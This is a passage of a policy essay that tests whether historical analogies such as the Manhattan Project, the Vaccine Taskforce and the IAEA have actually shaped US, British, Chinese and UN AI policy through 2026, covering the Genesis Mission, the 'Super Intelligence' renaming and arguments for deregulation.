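No bill to create the program has become law. Congress came closest in the annual defense act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a provision requiring senior Pentagon leaders to form a committee on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), they had to form it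 by April 2026. The committee must meet quarterly, assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

The act has nearly two dozen AI provisions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who reviewed them for the Institute for Law & AI, write that many are meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, while others require it to set standards for the AI it uses. These are ordinary procurement and oversight measures. Congress asked the Pentagon only to think about AGI, while the Commission had wanted the government to acquire it.

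A supporter could answer that the Manhattan Project also began with a committee. Roosevelt's advisers on uranium first met in October 1939, and he tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942. On that timetable, a Pentagon committee formed in 2026 might lead to a program in 2028, when Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project to be running. But the wartime program grew because the British reported that a bomb was feasible and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The existence of a committee is weak evidence that anything comparable will happen with AI.

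Later requests to Congress have been smaller than the Commission's. The advocacy group With Honor (2026) submitted its proposals for the next defense act in March 2026. Two of them concerned AGI, but neither called for building it. One would add an assessment of China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, and the other would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for dealing with threats from AGI.

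The Commission has also backed other ideas. In its 2025 report, it called for a new quantum technology initiative (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). In August 2026 Michael Kuiken, who had first proposed the AGI program, told Reuters that the most important recommendation was now a national data strategy (interview carried by the Chinese news site Guancha, 2026). He said China had spent five years learning to combine, label and refine data and get it quickly to the organizations that needed it. The 2026 report, published in November, contained 30 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as key. Radio Free Asia (2026) summarized its main concerns as AI, chips and data security.

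Members of Congress who worry about Chinese AI have meanwhile found a different precedent. In a joint report on Chinese models that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American phone companies. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was dangerous, but the companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen fear the same will happen with Chinese open-weight models, which American businesses already use widely.

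The Manhattan Project comparison supports racing to acquire a decisive capability. The report's recommendations are closer to what the Huawei comparison supports, which is finding out which foreign products are in use, warning the buyers and making sure there is an American alternative at a competitive price. The Huawei comparison also fits the evidence about China better, since it requires only that China be a capable commercial competitor.

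The Commission's comparison has so far failed the first two tests. Kuiken might fairly claim some credit for getting AGI into a federal statute at all. But by 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies were saying publicly that AGI was near, and Congress would probably have asked the Pentagon to study it even without the Commission.

### The Genesis Mission

The executive branch has done more than Congress in the Manhattan Project's name. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and puts the Department of Energy in charge.

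The program's main product is a computing platform. The department is to connect its supercomputers with the government's scientific data, use them to train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of an experiment. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the computers it could use, and 120 days to choose the first data and models. Within 270 days, by late August 2026, it was to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

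These deadlines have some of the urgency of a crash program, but the rest of the program looks little like the Manhattan Project. Its challenges range from critical materials to nuclear fusion, and the list changes every year. The department also hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which no single test could confirm the way the Trinity test confirmed the bomb. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) describes an article in which Darío Gil, the program's director, and the physicist Kathryn Moler call for scientists who use AI to publish their data, code and methods so that others can check the results. That makes the program much more like Apollo than the Manhattan Project, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, did compare it to Apollo.

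The order provided no money. Seven of its clauses make its provisions depend on Congress appropriating the funds, and one of those clauses covers the whole order. Lawyers routinely add such clauses to executive orders because a president can't spend money that Congress hasn't approved, but they are an important difference from the blank check that congressional leaders gave the bomb project in 1944.

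Money did follow. In July 2026, Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6 percent succeeded. Many more scientists would have taken funding if the budget had been larger.

If agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be 0.015 percent of GDP, about a twenty-sixth of the 0.4 percent that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took in their peak years. Spread over five years, it would be $1 billion a year, less than a hundredth of that peak share. Kuiken's program, which was also tiny compared with the Manhattan Project, would have cost at least twice as much. The five biggest corporate investors in AI infrastructure spend $5 billion in a little over two days.

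Even these comparisons may overstate the program's size, because some of the $5 billion commitment may not be new money. The federal government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development. Agencies could reach $5 billion, a fortieth of that, by redirecting grants they would have made anyway or by counting existing work on AI. To pass the second test, the program would have to raise federal spending on AI for science above what agencies already planned, and no one can tell from a headline total whether it does.

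The third test is even harder for Genesis, because much of the plan is older than the order. McKenzie describes the platform as a significant expansion of plans for scientific datasets in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In July 2024, before the administration took office, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill for a Department of Energy program called FASST, which would have used the same laboratories, computers and data to build AI for science and security. They proposed $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than twice what Genesis has been promised so far, but the bill didn't pass.

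The order added presidential backing. The Department of Energy can't tell the National Institutes of Health what to do, but 15 agencies now take part in Genesis, and the deadlines gave officials a reason to move quickly. This change probably came more from Trump's signature than from the sentence about the Manhattan Project, although the comparison may have helped officials persuade him to back the idea.

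### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence," or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence." The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

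Kratsios's task is awkward because researchers already use "superintelligence" for something far more advanced that nobody has built yet. The government's new usage includes even a program that sorts mail. The Commission had at least tried to define what the country should race to acquire. If "Super Intelligence" covers every AI system, the United States has had it for decades and has no goal left to race toward.

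The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, still uses the language of a race. It opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The site lists existing policies under a new name: the Genesis Mission, two July 2025 orders on data-center permits and technology exports, and several school programs. The renaming order is the only decision in this history that almost certainly would not have happened without its sponsor, but it adds no money and changes only terminology.

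Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump described its job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America continues to lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

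A president can tell agencies to work together, but can't give a task force money that Congress hasn't appropriated or powers that no law provides. Groves had the money and authority he needed for the Manhattan Project, and he directly controlled its factories. The Force can use only the authority its members already have. Clayton's authority may matter most because he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which examines unreleased AI models and has occasionally slowed their release. Led by an intelligence chief, the Force could therefore do more to control AI companies than to speed them up.

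On the third test, the White House had an adviser in charge of coordinating AI policy from January 2025, so a coordinating body would probably have existed anyway. The Force has more senior members, which could make its decisions more likely to be carried out, but it isn't yet a crash program.

### The race as an argument against rules

Besides asking for public money, advocates of speed have argued that the United States shouldn't regulate AI while it is racing China. The comparison may have the most influence on this question, because the government would only have to leave companies alone, which is cheap and which many politicians already favor.

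The most thorough critique is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that racing without safeguards will make the country safer overall. On the first, Abiri argues that a lead of a few months gained by skipping safety rules would soon disappear, because the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

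Abiri also collects evidence that politicians and companies use the argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation," not to adopt European-style regulations. That year OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces the argument through fights over antitrust and privacy that predate the current boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that a set of House antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter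 making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to the big technology companies.

Abiri and the AI Now Institute show that people made the argument, that it suited them, and that strong regulation often failed to pass, but not that the argument caused governments to hold back. The regulation also had other opponents. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. A US Chamber of Commerce official warned that it could hurt companies in the race with China. The full House never voted on the bill, largely because California's leaders objected, for reasons unrelated to China, that it would override their state's stronger law.

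The same problem affects Trump's decision in January 2025 to revoke President Biden's AI order. Trump said Biden's requirements threatened American technological leadership. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous summer because it said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform's passage on AI didn't mention China, so Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order even without the race with China.

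Abiri's best example is evidence against the argument's influence. In May 2025 the House voted, as part of the budget bill, to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, and even Cruz, its leading supporter, voted with the majority. Senators had heard the warning about China many times by then, but they cared more about protecting children, artists and the states' right to make their own laws. That September, California adopted safety and transparency rules for frontier AI companies.

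The idea then returned in a weaker form. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that opens by linking American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains." It told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. A June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation." Talk of a race probably made these orders easier to defend, but the administration already disliked regulation and needed little persuading.

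China is a second case, though its decisions are harder to see from outside. In July 2023 Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI that were much looser than their draft, dropping a general requirement to obtain a license in advance and a demand that AI output be true and accurate. Abiri cites scholars who attribute this leniency to competition with the West. That may be right, but no company could have met the demand for accuracy, so regulators had a practical reason to drop it. They also kept security assessments and the requirement that AI uphold "core socialist values," even though both slow companies down.

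Talk of a race can also support regulation. Fear of China led Washington to restrict exports of advanced chips, one of the strictest rules the AI industry faces and one Nvidia has fought for years. In 2021, the Biden administration declared that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Politicians seem to choose a policy first and then use the race to justify it.

That is the skeptics' view of historical analogies, which Yuen Foong Khong disputed in the case of Vietnam. Khong could read what Lyndon Johnson's advisers wrote to one another in private, but Abiri and the AI Now Institute have no similar records for AI. Such records would show whether officials who worried about safety changed their minds because of China. Until historians can read them, public speeches will show how officials justified their decisions but not how they made them.

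### Britain's AI taskforce

In Britain, a comparison with a crash program helped the cause of safety. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. The government said it had based the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which in 2020 had bought doses of several Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

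The government adopted some of the measures that the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce suggested, including appointing an outside leader who reported directly to the prime minister. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had run the Vaccine Taskforce on those terms. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI," took over the AI taskforce on the same terms in June 2023. Within months he had recruited researchers from leading universities and AI companies, much faster than a government department normally hires.

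The sums were much less alike. In December 2020 Britain's public auditors reported that the vaccine effort might cost up to £11.7 billion, more than a hundred times the AI taskforce's initial budget of £100 million. That budget was still a large increase for this kind of work, because no government had a comparable team testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so the AI taskforce passes the second test, at least within its small field.

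The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce didn't determine what the AI taskforce was for. At first the government emphasized building up British AI and spreading its use, along with safety. Under Hogarth the focus shifted to safety research and testing, and in November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Its main goal changed within months even though the comparison stayed the same, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce kept the single, obvious goal it started with.

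Britain would probably have set up the taskforce even without the vaccine precedent. The government had promised a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, a month before it announced the money and cited the vaccines, and ChatGPT had also made AI an urgent subject for governments. It is much less certain that, without the precedent, the taskforce would have had an outsider in charge and freedom to hire quickly. Both features helped produce the institute that later measured how fast AI was improving at hacking.

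This is the clearest case of a comparison affecting AI policy. Officials used it as a model for organizing a team, which they could do because many of them had worked with the Vaccine Taskforce three years earlier, while nobody in Washington has worked on the Manhattan Project.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Advocates of caution have had less success with the nuclear precedent they favor most, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They imagined an authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers used their systems. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he was favorable to the idea.

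The United Nations has since created AI institutions much weaker than the IAEA. Guterres's advisory body on AI considered an international agency in its final report of September 2024 but didn't recommend setting one up yet. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting for governments to discuss it, but neither can inspect a data center. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change more than the IAEA. Canada and France had proposed an AI version of the climate panel in 2018, so the UN panel would probably exist even if nobody had compared AI oversight to nuclear inspection.

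The American government is a large part of the reason AI has no international inspectorate. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. An inspectorate without the United States would have little to inspect, because most of the leading AI companies are there.

Three years isn't a long wait, however. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Its inspectors got the job of checking all the nuclear material in most countries only after the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. A supporter of an AI agency can reasonably say the idea is on schedule. But AI is moving much faster than nuclear technology did, so an agency that took as long to set up would probably be too late to do what Altman had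 in mind.

### Washington and the July statement

The AI workers who signed the July 2026 statement asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The administration's public response was mostly unfavorable, and by September Trump had rejected calls to regulate the pace of AI. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the renaming as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development."

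The White House did encourage the companies to make their own promises. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord on the day of the renaming, after a summit with Trump. A headline from the trade publication Deadline, linked by Political Wire, calls it a "morally binding" pact for the companies to regulate themselves. A moral obligation is weaker than what the workers wanted, because a company that breaks one pays no fine.

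Trump's November agreement with Xi Jinping on "joint guardrails" is closer to the request because it involves China. But the two governments had already arranged a formal dialogue on AI in September, and each had its own reasons to want one. The statement probably did no more than add to the pressure.

The outcome is poor evidence about how much historical comparisons influence policy. The comparison between the workers and the bomb scientists came mainly from commentators and individual signatories. The signatories were mostly responding to recent progress in AI and to the break-in at Hugging Face.

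Specific events have influenced the administration more than any historical precedent. The administration says it is winning a second Manhattan Project, but after companies told officials what their models might soon be able to break, it reportedly asked them to pause their cryptography research. That request was one of the most restrictive steps Washington has taken on AI.
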